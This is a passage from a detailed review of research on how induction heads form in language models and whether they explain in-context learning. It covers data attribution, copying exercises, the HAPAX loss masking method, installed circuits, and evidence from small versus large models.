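Chance had little effect on when induction heads emerged. The researchers trained six configurations with three random seeds each, and the standard deviation of the emergence point was between about 2% and 16%. The smeared-key experiment compared only single runs, but a large shift there would be hard to attribute to chance.

Batch size therefore moves induction heads fairly predictably, but Aoyama and colleagues don't report whether in-context learning moves with them and leave that question to future work. They did measure how well the whole model completes repeated random sequences, using the average rank of the correct token and the share of cases in which it ranks first, and fitted a separate formula to each measure.

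For batches of 16 sequences with 128 tokens each, the formulas put the start of the rise at about 21 million tokens for prefix matching, 18 million for average rank and 99 million for accuracy. With Pythia's settings, the figures are about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 billion. In both cases average rank starts to rise at about the same time as prefix matching, but accuracy takes almost five times as many tokens in the first case and only slightly more in the second. Accuracy can't rise until the model ranks the correct token first, so it can stay flat while the model is already improving. Whether an ability appears to move with the heads can therefore depend on how it is measured. The in-context learning score doesn't have this threshold, because it is a difference between losses.

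Models whose induction heads formed earlier also weren't always better. With 1,024-token contexts, larger batches made the heads form after fewer steps, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse. This is weak evidence about in-context learning, because the researchers calculated that loss on chunks of only 64 tokens, which are too short to include token 500.

### Repetition in the training text

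To separate repetition from context length, Aoyama and colleagues selected natural texts so that a chosen share of chunks contained at least one repeated pair of adjacent tokens. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and to a higher level, but didn't significantly change when the rise began. When only 30% of chunks had a repeated pair, induction heads didn't emerge.

They then generated text with token statistics from the web and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4 in 10. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E is again followed by F. But the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows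 the last F, so the reliability is 2 in 4.

Across 60 models, reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, but not with the values swapped, although both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense, because a copying rule that is wrong nine times out of ten is of little use however often it applies. The boundary between success and failure lies at about

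reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

so a frequency of 10% requires a reliability of about 37%, and a frequency of 50% requires about 20%.

The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token stretches of the researchers' web text, the average frequency is about 17% and the average reliability about 7%, far below the boundary, yet models trained on such stretches still form induction heads. Natural repetition is probably more concentrated, with some names and phrases recurring very reliably and most words hardly at all, whereas every token in the artificial text had the same reliability. In further tests on fully synthetic text, word-like categories and a realistic mix of common and rare tokens also helped heads form near the boundary.

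### Removing and duplicating influential texts

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the training data and measured in-context learning as well. They first estimated how much each training text contributes to an induction head:

1. They chose one induction head and measured how much its output raises the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences.
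2. They calculated the change to the head's weights that would increase this quantity fastest.
3. For every text in the relevant stretch of training, they calculated how learning from it would change the same weights.
4. They compared the two directions, with a correction for the curvature of the loss. A text scores highly if learning from it should strengthen the head.

The influence of a text z is −∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇f, where L is the loss on the text, H is the curvature of the loss and f is the quantity from the first step. The gradients and the curvature are taken with respect to the head's own weights. The formula gives an estimate based on small changes, so the researchers tested it by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters.

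In one set of runs, the models were not trained on the most influential texts, about a tenth of those in that stretch of training. In another, the researchers inserted extra copies of these texts. For the smallest model, they duplicated 100,000 of roughly a million texts at step 900. Removing the influential texts delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating them made it form earlier. Doing the same to randomly chosen texts made almost no difference. With enough further training, the heads became similarly strong in all the runs.

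The influential texts were spread evenly over training. When the researchers replaced those in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential texts from other periods, the replacements still strengthened the head more than random texts did. The head also kept developing when the researchers excluded a random 95% of the data in those steps. These results make it unlikely that a burst of repetitive data triggers the phase change.

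They also limit the claim that model size doesn't matter. In the 160-million-parameter model, the chosen head was well developed by step 800, or about 1.7 billion tokens. In the 14-million-parameter model, this took until about step 2,000, or 4.2 billion tokens. Both models had the same batch size and context length, but the smaller one is well below the 50-million-parameter minimum in Aoyama and colleagues' fit.

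In-context learning changed in the same direction as the induction head, falling when the researchers removed the influential texts and rising when they duplicated them. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, but acknowledge that "latent confounders remain a possibility".

Their in-context learning score is the loss at token 500 minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss at token 50. Suppose a model's loss averages 4.0 nats over the first 50 tokens and is 3.2 at token 50 and 2.8 at token 500. The original score gives 0.4 nats of in-context learning and the altered one gives 1.2, two thirds of which comes from the first 50 tokens. A skill that draws on only the previous 30 tokens would help equally at tokens 50 and 500, so it would raise the altered score without affecting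 the original.

The in-context learning score is also a difference between two losses, so a change in the score doesn't show which loss changed. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues found that adding data in this way had almost no effect on the models' overall loss on Wikipedia text. A higher score could then mean slightly better predictions late in a text or slightly worse ones near the start. Separate curves for the two losses would show which.

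### Two routes from the data to the score

A more basic problem is that many of the influential texts reward any method of copying. They include XML files with recurring tags, mathematical documents in LaTeX, program code and rows from a database. Some are close to meaningless, such as the letters "Aczg" repeated over and over.

Training on repetitive data probably strengthens the induction head. But the model may also learn to raise the probability of any tag that has already appeared, wherever it appeared, or to recognise longer phrases than a simple induction head can match. Like the induction head, these skills help more at token 500 than at token 50. Repetitive data can therefore change the in-context learning score independently of the induction head, and the published curves don't show how much of the change is due to the head.

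Random texts contain less repetition than the influential ones, so inserting them doesn't control for repetition. Chen and colleagues also built a stricter control from texts with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and predictability. These texts strengthened the head less than the influential ones did, so the method selects for something besides the amount of short repetition. But this comparison measured only the strength of the head. Measuring in-context learning in the same runs would be more informative, because if the head determines the in-context learning score, two datasets that produce equally strong heads should produce equal scores, whatever else the model learns from them.

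Removing the heads is another way to separate the routes. In the 14-million-parameter model, the researchers switched off the chosen head at successive checkpoints and measured how far the logit of the correct token fell on an artificial copying task. The fall closely followed the prefix-matching score under every change to the data, so the head produces the copying on that task. The same test on Wikipedia text would show how much of the shift in in-context learning depends on the head.

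In larger models, the measurement would have to cover all the induction heads at once, because measuring one head can miss compensation by others. When the researchers changed the data for the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while several others rose.

### Practice at copying with a fixed amount of training

If induction heads determine in-context learning, training that strengthens them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed short copying exercises into ordinary training text. In the first version, each exercise had 20 random tokens, a separator and the same 20 tokens again. The second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and the third mixed the two. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the ordinary texts, and this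 share fell steadily to zero by the end.

All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps, so models that spent more steps on exercises spent fewer on natural text. The researchers tested the finished models on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list, with ten worked examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy.

| Parameters | Natural text only | Forward copying | Reversed copying | Both kinds |
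|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 5.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 billion | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 billion | 20.0% | 15.2% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

The exercises didn't consistently improve performance at any model size, and they clearly hurt it at 1 billion parameters. This was true even on tasks where the model could copy the answer from the prompt. When the task was to choose the first of three items, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 69% after training only on natural text and 52% after practice at forward copying. On 14 standard benchmarks, the models scored about the same.

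In the two smaller model sizes, the exercises created somewhat more induction heads, as measured by prefix-matching scores, and placed them in earlier layers, but did not reliably improve accuracy. This is the clearest sign in the study that a model can have more induction activity without better in-context learning. In the 1-billion-parameter models, though, the exercises strengthened neither. The model trained only on natural text had the higher early peak in induction scores, the wider spread of induction heads (12, against 6 in the forward-copying model) and the best task performance, so stronger induction and better in-context learning went together at that size.

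The exercises also resemble the prefix-matching test, so a model could become good at repeated random sequences without using the same heads more on natural text. Sabry and Belz tried to limit this problem by testing with sequences of 500 tokens instead of 20.

Sabry and Belz also checked how much the models relied on these heads. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on natural text, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered average accuracy by 19.5%, from 20.0% to about 16.1%. In the forward-copying model, the same removal lowered it by 14.5%, from 15.2% to about 13.0%. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. They conclude that training on natural text produces induction heads that the model depends on, while training on the exercises tends to produce redundant ones.

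The natural-text model was still about 3 percentage points ahead without these heads, compared with nearly 5 with them. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from something else, possibly the larger amount of natural text it was trained on. At 1 billion parameters, models trained with exercises had a perplexity of 14.9 on held-out text, compared with 14.1 for those trained without them, a difference of about 0.06 nats in loss. At 0.13 billion parameters, the difference was at least about 0.17 nats. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the reduction in natural text may explain part of their result.

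These findings don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who found a shift in loss while the heads were forming, in runs where the heads later converged to similar strength. Sabry and Belz measured few-shot accuracy in finished models and have no record of when the heads formed. But their results do show that a higher induction score can't replace a measurement of in-context learning. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues generated artificial repetitive text from patterns in the influential samples. It raised the score of the main induction head by 10% to 16% across the four Pythia sizes, but that increase by itself doesn't imply better in-context learning.

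Another limit of training on chosen data is that rewarding a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the expected head will form. No model scored above about 0.04 for attention suited to reversed copying, even when its training included reversed exercises.

### Changing how much each token counts

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, kept the training text but changed how much individual tokens count in the loss. They start with a trained language model of 3 million parameters, make many small random changes to its weights near the trained solution, and measure how the loss on each token varies together with the contribution of each component, such as an attention head. This gives a table of "susceptibilities", with one row for each component and one column for each token in its context.

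The table, χ, estimates how a small change in the data, dh, would alter the model's structure, dμ:

dμ = χ dh

The researchers invert the equation to find the change in data that should produce a chosen change in structure. They break χ down into pairs, each linking a pattern across tokens to a pattern across components with strength σ. In this model, the second strongest pair links tokens that complete a repeated sequence to the heads of the induction circuit. Shifting the data by 1/σ along that token pattern should shift the circuit by one unit.

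Wang and Murfet retrained the model with tokens weighted along this pattern. More weight on induction tokens made the circuit form earlier, while less weight delayed or prevented it. The equation strictly describes only small changes. It also relies on what the researchers call a hypothesis, that ordinary training finds the solutions favoured by the underlying statistical theory. The retraining results are some evidence that the approach works outside those limits.

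For in-context learning, however, this intervention has the same weakness as duplicating repetitive texts. Increasing the loss weight on tokens that a model can predict by copying rewards every mechanism that copies, not just induction heads. Decreasing the weight is a milder form of masking the loss on those tokens, and it reduces the reward for all of those mechanisms too.

### Installing the circuit before training

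Putting the circuit into a model before training avoids this problem, since the model can learn from the same kind of text as its control. Fittschen and colleagues did this in a model with 127 million parameters. They trained a donor model on 100 million words of English, then discarded its vocabulary and the layers tied to it. They copied parts of the rest into an otherwise randomly initialized model and trained that model on 30 million words of different English text.

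An ordinary model reached a median perplexity of 88.4 after the 30 million words, and one that started with the whole donor reached 70.9. Starting with the donor therefore lowered the loss by about 0.22 nats. The table shows how much of this reduction each set of components recovered.

| Starting point | Share of the donor's gain |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
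| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six circuit heads | 79% |
| Circuit built by hand | 102% |

The hand-built circuit was based on measurements of the donor's behaviour on random tokens and copied none of the donor's weights, so it contained no knowledge of English. It still helped slightly more than the donor did. The installed heads also stayed in use. When the researchers trained from the same donor with three different seeds, the induction heads appeared in nearly the same places each time, whereas without a donor those places didn't overlap at all.

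The timing supports the same interpretation. In a longer run, the model with the full donor had its largest advantage, about 30% lower perplexity, while it was the only model with induction heads. Most of that advantage disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words, when the ordinary model formed its own induction heads. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts this interval fairly well.

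The results for separate parts of the circuit are harder to interpret. The first layer with two previous-token heads recovered 64% of the gain without any induction heads, and adding the four induction heads recovered only another 15 percentage points. A model with ready-made previous-token heads may quickly develop its own induction heads, which would fit Singh and colleagues' account that the parts speed one another up. It may also use the previous-token heads to predict common phrases, which doesn't involve induction. The smeared-key experiment is ambiguous in the same way.

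The opposite test also depends heavily on the first layer. Replacing the first layer and all six heads in the donor with random weights left only 6% of the gain, while replacing just the six heads left 59%. The first layer is part of the circuit because it supplies a constant signal that the previous-token heads need, but copying or erasing the whole layer affects more than induction.

Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity and state that they didn't evaluate in-context learning. Perplexity averaged over all positions can't show whether the installed circuit helped more at token 500 than at token 50. Their models have 2,048-token contexts, so researchers could calculate the in-context learning score from similar runs with saved checkpoints. A model with only the first layer and the previous-token heads would be a useful control. If the score rose early only with the complete circuit,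 the gain would be hard to attribute to repetitive data or to previous-token information in general.

Even that result would apply mainly to early training. After 300 million words, the model that started from the English donor had a perplexity of 32.9 and the ordinary model had 33.2, a gap within the variation between seeds. Another model did better than both, at 32.2, although its donor was trained on sequences of brackets and had no induction heads to pass on.

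## Training without a reward for copying

Most of the experiments so far made induction heads form earlier or later, or made them stronger. Kerem Sahin and six colleagues instead tried to stop models from learning to copy, and then tested what else the models could learn from context. Their study, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, focuses on abstractive tasks, where a few examples in the prompt demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital, and the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. If induction heads are the basis of most in-context learning, a model with few of them should do badly at these tasks.

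### Suppressing the heads directly

Sahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads directly by adding the average prefix-matching score of all heads to the loss, so that training would push the score down. When they calculated this penalty on random sequences, the model still copied in natural text. When they calculated it on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy random sequences. Its heads had learned to attend one position further along, presumably because a previous-token head had already written the required token there.

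The researchers also reset any head to random weights once its prefix-matching score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then formed three times as many heads with scores above 0.25 as it normally would. When they also reset the optimiser's stored statistics for those heads, training stalled.

So when copying lowers the loss, models tend to learn some way to do it. The penalty experiment also shows that a model with a low prefix-matching score may still be able to copy.

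*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models whose training still rewards copying, but which have a separate component for it, so the attention heads don't have to do it. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models, yet had only 4 induction heads outside that component, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The number of induction heads seems to depend on how much copying the attention heads need to do.

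### The masking rule

Sahin and colleagues' method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if it completes a pair of adjacent tokens that has already occurred in the same context, so training doesn't reward the model for predicting it. ("Hapax" is a term for a word that occurs only once in a text.) The token stays in the input, and the model can still use it to predict later ones.

Take the sentence "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs Dursley left", with each word as one token. The first four words complete no earlier pair, so they all count. The rule treats the other three as follows:

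| Token | Pair it completes | Does it count towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Second "Mrs" | "and Mrs" (new) | Yes |
| Second "Dursley" | "Mrs Dursley" (repeated) | No |
| "left" | "Dursley left" (new) | Yes |

The second "Mrs" still counts because an induction head at "and" would have nothing to match. In a longer repeated phrase, every token after the first is masked.

The rule removes the reward for correct copying but still penalizes incorrect copying. At the second "Dursley", an induction head would attend to "smiled" and raise its probability, making the correct word, "left", less likely. The model is penalized for this mistake but gets no reward when the same head correctly predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs". Whenever a prediction counts in training, copying what followed the current token earlier is wrong, so a HAPAX model should learn to avoid it. This affects several of the results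 below.

The mask also covers many tokens that models could predict without copying, such as "the" in a second "of the". *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) gives an idea of how many. In part of the Pile, 41% to 44% of tokens completed a repeated pair, depending on the tokeniser, but only about 4% completed a repeated pair that was rare in the whole collection. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the figures were 20% to 23% and about 2%. HAPAX models can still learn common phrases, because the mask doesn't cover a phrase's first occurrence in each context.

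### The models and the control

The main experiment compares two models, each with 1 billion parameters and 128 attention heads. Both used the Pythia models' settings and trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile. For the HAPAX model, 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%) didn't count towards the loss.

A model that gets feedback on fewer tokens might copy badly simply because it has learned less. To test this, the researchers trained a control with randomly chosen tokens masked. After 5,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, the results were:

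| Model | Accuracy on repeated random tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Random masking barely affected copying, so the HAPAX model's poor copying comes from which tokens the rule masks, not how many.

The HAPAX model's loss is 1.09 nats higher than the ordinary model's. A model could copy 31.7% of the tokens from earlier in the text. If the two models predict the remaining tokens equally well, the whole difference comes from the copyable tokens and averages about 3.4 nats for each. On those tokens, the HAPAX model then gives the correct answer about a thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model gives it. A difference this large is consistent with the HAPAX model avoiding repetition, rather than merely lacking practice at it.

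### Effects on copying and induction heads

At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model still scored about 94%, the HAPAX model had reached roughly 30%, so it must have learned some copying after step 5,000.

The HAPAX model also did much worse on extractive tasks, in which the answer is in the prompt. Across 28 of these tasks, average accuracy was about 51% for the ordinary model and 30% for the HAPAX model. The difference was statistically significant on 24 tasks, and the ordinary model did better on 23 of them. When the task was to give the first of three listed words, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. But the HAPAX model could still find a colour in a list of animals almost as well as the ordinary model (60.2% against 63.4%), so it could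 still retrieve some words from the prompt.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point. Their scores rose sharply early in training and then declined. Only one head in the HAPAX model ever passed 80%, and prefix matching developed gradually over about 1,800 steps (3.8 billion tokens).

Many of the heads that still matched prefixes no longer copied. In each model, Sahin and colleagues disabled the ten highest-scoring heads one at a time. Six of the ten in the HAPAX model had been lowering the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. A head that finds the token to copy can also help the model avoid that token, and the masking rule rewards this.

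### Abstractive tasks

The researchers then tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. Even in these tasks, a model can sometimes copy the answer from an example. One task asks which instrument a musician plays, and there are only four possible answers, so one of the five examples often has the correct one. The researchers therefore ran each task with randomly chosen examples (standard prompts) and again with examples that never had the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy.

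| Type of task (number) | Ordinary, standard | HAPAX, standard | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
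| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Overall, the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one on standard prompts and better on prompts that excluded the answer, where it did better on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a significant difference.

The large loss on sentence-level tasks comes from classifying news articles by topic, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and answering multiple-choice questions. These tasks have few possible answers, so the right one is usually among the examples. When the right answer was missing from the examples, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, which suggests that it had mostly been repeating labels.

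Neither type of prompt gives a fair comparison on tasks with few possible answers, because standard prompts favour a model that repeats labels and prompts without the right label favour one that avoids repeating them. If there are only two labels and all five examples have the wrong one, a model can get the right answer by choosing the label missing from the examples. A larger HAPAX model seems to have done this. It classified sentiment correctly 86.7% of the time when no example had the right label, but only 28.8% of the time with standard prompts. If it were classifying the text by its sentiment, it shouldn't do so much worse when the examples include the right label.

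The tasks on translation, word forms and word meanings provide a better comparison because their answers rarely recur, so excluding the answer from the examples makes almost no difference. Across these 12 tasks, the HAPAX model averaged 17.3% and the ordinary model 13.0%. Some of this advantage may come from not copying a wrong answer from an example, but there's no sign that abstractive learning suffered.

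The second, larger pair of models has 2.8 billion parameters each and was trained on 52.4 billion tokens. The HAPAX version scored 25.2% on the abstractive tasks with standard prompts, against 23.0% for the ordinary one. With the answer excluded, it scored 30.3% against 18.4%. On the same 12 translation and word tasks, it averaged 22.8% against 18.4%. The HAPAX version did worse on all 28 extractive tasks.

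The timing of these abilities also bears on the co-occurrence argument. In two further pairs of 1-billion-parameter models with different random seeds, the ordinary models' in-context learning scores peaked at step 1,600 (3.4 billion tokens). With the answer excluded, abstractive accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 (6.3 billion tokens), then rose in the ordinary and HAPAX models together. Abstractive learning therefore began at about the same time in both kinds of model, well after the ordinary models' phase change, even though the HAPAX models had no phase change. It evidently does not require an abrupt rise in induction heads.

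### What the in-context learning score measures

In the same two pairs, the ordinary models reached 0.45 nats of in-context learning and then settled at 0.42, close to the 0.4 nats in the Anthropic study. The HAPAX models' scores stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became steadily more negative. By this measure, these models predicted worse with more context, although they were learning to use examples in the prompt.

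The explanation is that a text offers more to copy the longer it gets. Suppose a model could copy 20% of tokens at position 50 and 40% at position 500. Suppose also that the ordinary and HAPAX models have the same losses on tokens they can't copy, 3.0 nats at position 50 and 2.9 at position 500. On copyable tokens, the ordinary model has a loss of 1 nat and the HAPAX model has a loss of 6. These numbers are invented, but they show how the average behaves:

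| Model | Average loss at token 50 | Average loss at token 500 | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.60 | 2.14 | 0.46 |
| HAPAX | 3.60 | 4.14 | −0.54 |

Both models improve by only 0.1 nats on tokens they can't copy. The rest of the score reflects how well they predict copyable tokens, which make up more of the text at position 500.

Sahin and colleagues checked this by recalculating the score only from texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model's score then rose gradually instead of jumping, and it didn't differ significantly from the HAPAX model's. The jump that Olsson and colleagues used to identify the phase change therefore comes mostly from tokens that a model can copy. This confirms on a large sample what the Harry Potter passage suggested.

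By token 500, most common pairs have already occurred, so the tokens that remain after filtering are unusually hard to predict. The recalculated score therefore probably understates how much the model uses context, but it's unlikely to hide a sudden jump.

*Zoology* (2023) found a similar effect when comparing attention with gated convolutions, which also combine information from different positions. Most of the difference in perplexity came from tokens that could be copied from earlier in the context. Tokens that completed a pair that had occurred earlier in the context and was rare in training made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the difference.

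Experiments on fully trained models also support the distinction. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the in-context learning score more than removing function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. Removing function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three more models.

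### Consequences for the induction-head hypothesis

When training did not reward copying, most of the strong induction heads failed to form and the in-context learning score no longer jumped. This strengthens the link between induction heads and the score. It also complements the smeared-key experiment, in which making induction easier produced a jump in a model that otherwise had none.

However, masking removes the reward for every method of copying, and so does reducing the weight of the same tokens. The models that copied despite the penalty on prefix matching show that copying can use a different attention pattern. HAPAX is strong evidence that the score depends on copying, but it is evidence that the score depends on induction heads only to the extent that those heads do the copying. Experiments on removing heads suggest that induction heads do most of the copying in small attention-only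 models.

The results also weaken the case that induction heads explain other kinds of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues preferred their in-context learning score to few-shot accuracy because it was more general, and they expected the two to correlate on average. In the HAPAX models, the score is negative while accuracy on abstractive tasks is at least as good as usual. The evidence from timing and smeared keys that induction heads raise the score therefore does little to explain how a model learns such tasks.

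### How far the results go

HAPAX reduced prefix matching but did not eliminate it. One reason may be that previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as combining the pieces of a word. To test this, the researchers took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers, whose weights were still random, rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads evidently have a slight tendency to match prefixes before any training, but 0.122 is too low to explain how one HAPAX head reached nearly 100%.

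The results for each task come from one random seed at each model size. The two extra pairs of models showed the same overall pattern, with 8 and 9 heads above 80% in the ordinary models and 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models. These runs used different hardware and numerical precision, so the pattern is less likely to depend on the original set-up.

The accuracies are also modest. Neither 1-billion-parameter model got more than 12% of the words right in any of the eight translation tasks, and both scored below 3% on synonyms and antonyms. Going from one example to five improved accuracy on most tasks, so the models learned something from the prompt. But when a model names the capital of a country, the fact comes from its weights, and the examples only show what kind of answer to give. Abstractive learning that depends more on the prompt might need induction heads more.

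### Could approximate copying explain the rest?

A defender of the strong hypothesis can reply that HAPAX removed only the reward for exact copying, while the hypothesis also covers induction heads that match and copy similar tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model that Olsson and colleagues studied had a head that helped translate between English, French and German and scored 0.85 on prefix matching. Another head, which scored 0.94, helped classify phrases such as "purple snake" by finding earlier phrases of the same kind. An English word earlier in the text doesn't cause HAPAX to mask its French equivalent, so heads could still learn this approximate form of copying.

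Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) give a concrete version of this reply in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They looked for heads that copy whole words or names rather than single tokens. In their test, a sequence that ends with a multi-token word starts to repeat. If a head raises the probability of the word's second token before the repeat reaches the first, it is probably copying the whole word. These "concept induction heads" attend to the end of the word they are about to copy, whereas ordinary induction heads attend to its first token.

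Removing concept induction heads from Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying. Removing ordinary induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. With 32 ordinary induction heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

Sahin and colleagues applied the same test and found that concept induction heads were about as strong in the HAPAX model as in the ordinary one. This could explain why translation didn't suffer. It also suggests that concept heads don't have to develop from heads that copy exactly, although Feucht and colleagues saw signs that they did in OLMo-2-7B.

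The strong hypothesis survives if concept heads, which copy meanings, count as induction heads, but the evidence from timing and smeared keys doesn't automatically extend to them. That evidence concerns heads that match random tokens exactly, and a score that mostly reflects exact copying. Feucht and colleagues found little overlap between the top concept heads and the top heads for copying single tokens.

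A stricter version of HAPAX also masked tokens that complete a pair similar to an earlier one, measured by the ordinary model's token vectors. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and reduced accuracy on repeated random tokens by 89%. Average accuracy on abstractive tasks with standard prompts fell to 10.9%, compared with the ordinary model's 20.6%, but translation improved from 4.3% to 7.9%. The average may have fallen because many abstractive tasks depend on approximate copying, or because the model had too few tokens left to learn from. A control with 52.5% of tokens masked at random would help separate these explanations.

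Other evidence suggests that approximate repetition in the training text matters. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for pairs of phrases in the same text that follow a similar template. They treated two phrases as parallel if training a model on one made it better at predicting the other. They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each pair with a random one and continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. Few-shot accuracy fell by 51%, compared with 2% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

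Accuracy still fell substantially when the researchers altered only the parallel phrases that weren't exact repetitions. HAPAX keeps most of those phrases in the loss, so its models may have learned abstractive tasks from them. This supports the idea that models learn from approximate patterns, but it doesn't show that they use induction heads to do so.

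## From small models to large ones

The most detailed evidence for the hypothesis comes from models with at most six layers, while today's language models have dozens of layers and billions of parameters. Olsson and colleagues therefore also studied six full-scale models, from one with 4 layers and 13 million parameters to one with 40 layers and 13 billion. In their last argument, they extrapolate from small models to large ones. Induction heads seem to produce most in-context learning in small models, and large models look the same on the available measurements, so induction heads probably produce most of it in large models too.

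### The case for continuity

All six full-scale models form induction heads and go through the phase change. Both before and after the change, they have roughly as much in-context learning as the small models, and their PCA paths are similar. Olsson and colleagues argue that if a different mechanism took over above some size, their measurements should show some sign of it, and they see none.

The argument has some force because the full-scale models cover a thousandfold range of sizes, and a new mechanism would have to produce a jump of the same height at about the same point in training. But the researchers warn against extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, since some abilities, such as arithmetic, can appear abruptly as models grow.

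The paper's own measurements also show some differences between small and large models. In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, where they can only affect the prediction directly. In the models with 24 and 40 layers, most form in the first half, so at least 12 later layers can process their output. The copied token may then be an input to further computation instead of the model's answer. Besides being larger, the full-scale models were trained on an improved dataset, and some of their heads can attend only to nearby tokens.

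The number of possible circuits grows quickly with model size. A small two-layer model has 24 heads, which form 144 pairs with one head in each layer. The 40-layer model has 1,600 heads and about 1.2 million pairs in different layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider other kinds of composition the most compelling alternative explanation for large models.

### One checkpoint inside the window

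The researchers saved the full-scale models at doubling intervals, from step 32 to step 131,072, with one or two more checkpoints at the end. Step 2,048 corresponds to 2.15 billion tokens, or about a million tokens per step. At that rate, these are the checkpoints around the phase change:

| Step | Tokens | Between 2.5 and 5 billion? | Between 1 and 3 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.07 billion | No | Yes |
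| 2,048 | 2.15 billion | No | Yes |
| 4,096 | 4.29 billion | Yes | No |
| 8,192 | 8.59 billion | No | No |

Only one checkpoint falls inside the main text's window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, compared with about 50 for each small model. Even the window the researchers give for the small models, 1 to 3 billion tokens, contains only two.

Suppose a large model forms its induction heads at 2.3 billion tokens and its in-context learning improves at 4.1 billion. Both changes would first appear at the 4.29-billion-token checkpoint, so they would look simultaneous. In a small model, the same delay would span about 35 checkpoints.

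The two largest models may have no checkpoint in the main text's window. They trained on more tokens per step after step 2,048. If the increase averaged more than a third over the next 2,048 steps, their next checkpoint came after 5 billion tokens.

The timing in large models therefore shows only that the two changes happen within about one doubling of the training data. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that seeing them happen together is less surprising with so few checkpoints. If two unrelated changes were equally likely to fall in any of the 14 gaps between 15 checkpoints, they would share a gap in about one model in 14, and more often if both tend to come early. Agreement across six models still makes pure coincidence unlikely. But these checkpoints can't show which change came first, or whether other changes came between them.

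### How the ratings weaken with size

Interventions could make up for the coarse timing, but the study has none at this scale. The researchers report smeared-key results only for models with one and two layers, and they removed heads only from the small models. They explain that a larger model has more heads and each test takes more compute, so the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. Testing a model with a thousand times as many parameters would take about ten thousand times as much compute. Removing only the induction heads at a few checkpoints would have taken far less. Other researchers, including Crosbie and Shutova (2024), have since removed induction heads from finished pretrained models, but this doesn't show what the heads did when in-context learning first improved.

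Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence separately for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs and large models. They call the evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning "strong, causal" in both kinds of small model, but "medium, correlational and mechanistic" in large ones. They call the evidence that the heads contribute most in-context learning "strong, causal" in small attention-only models, "medium, causal" in small models with MLPs and "medium, correlational" in large models.

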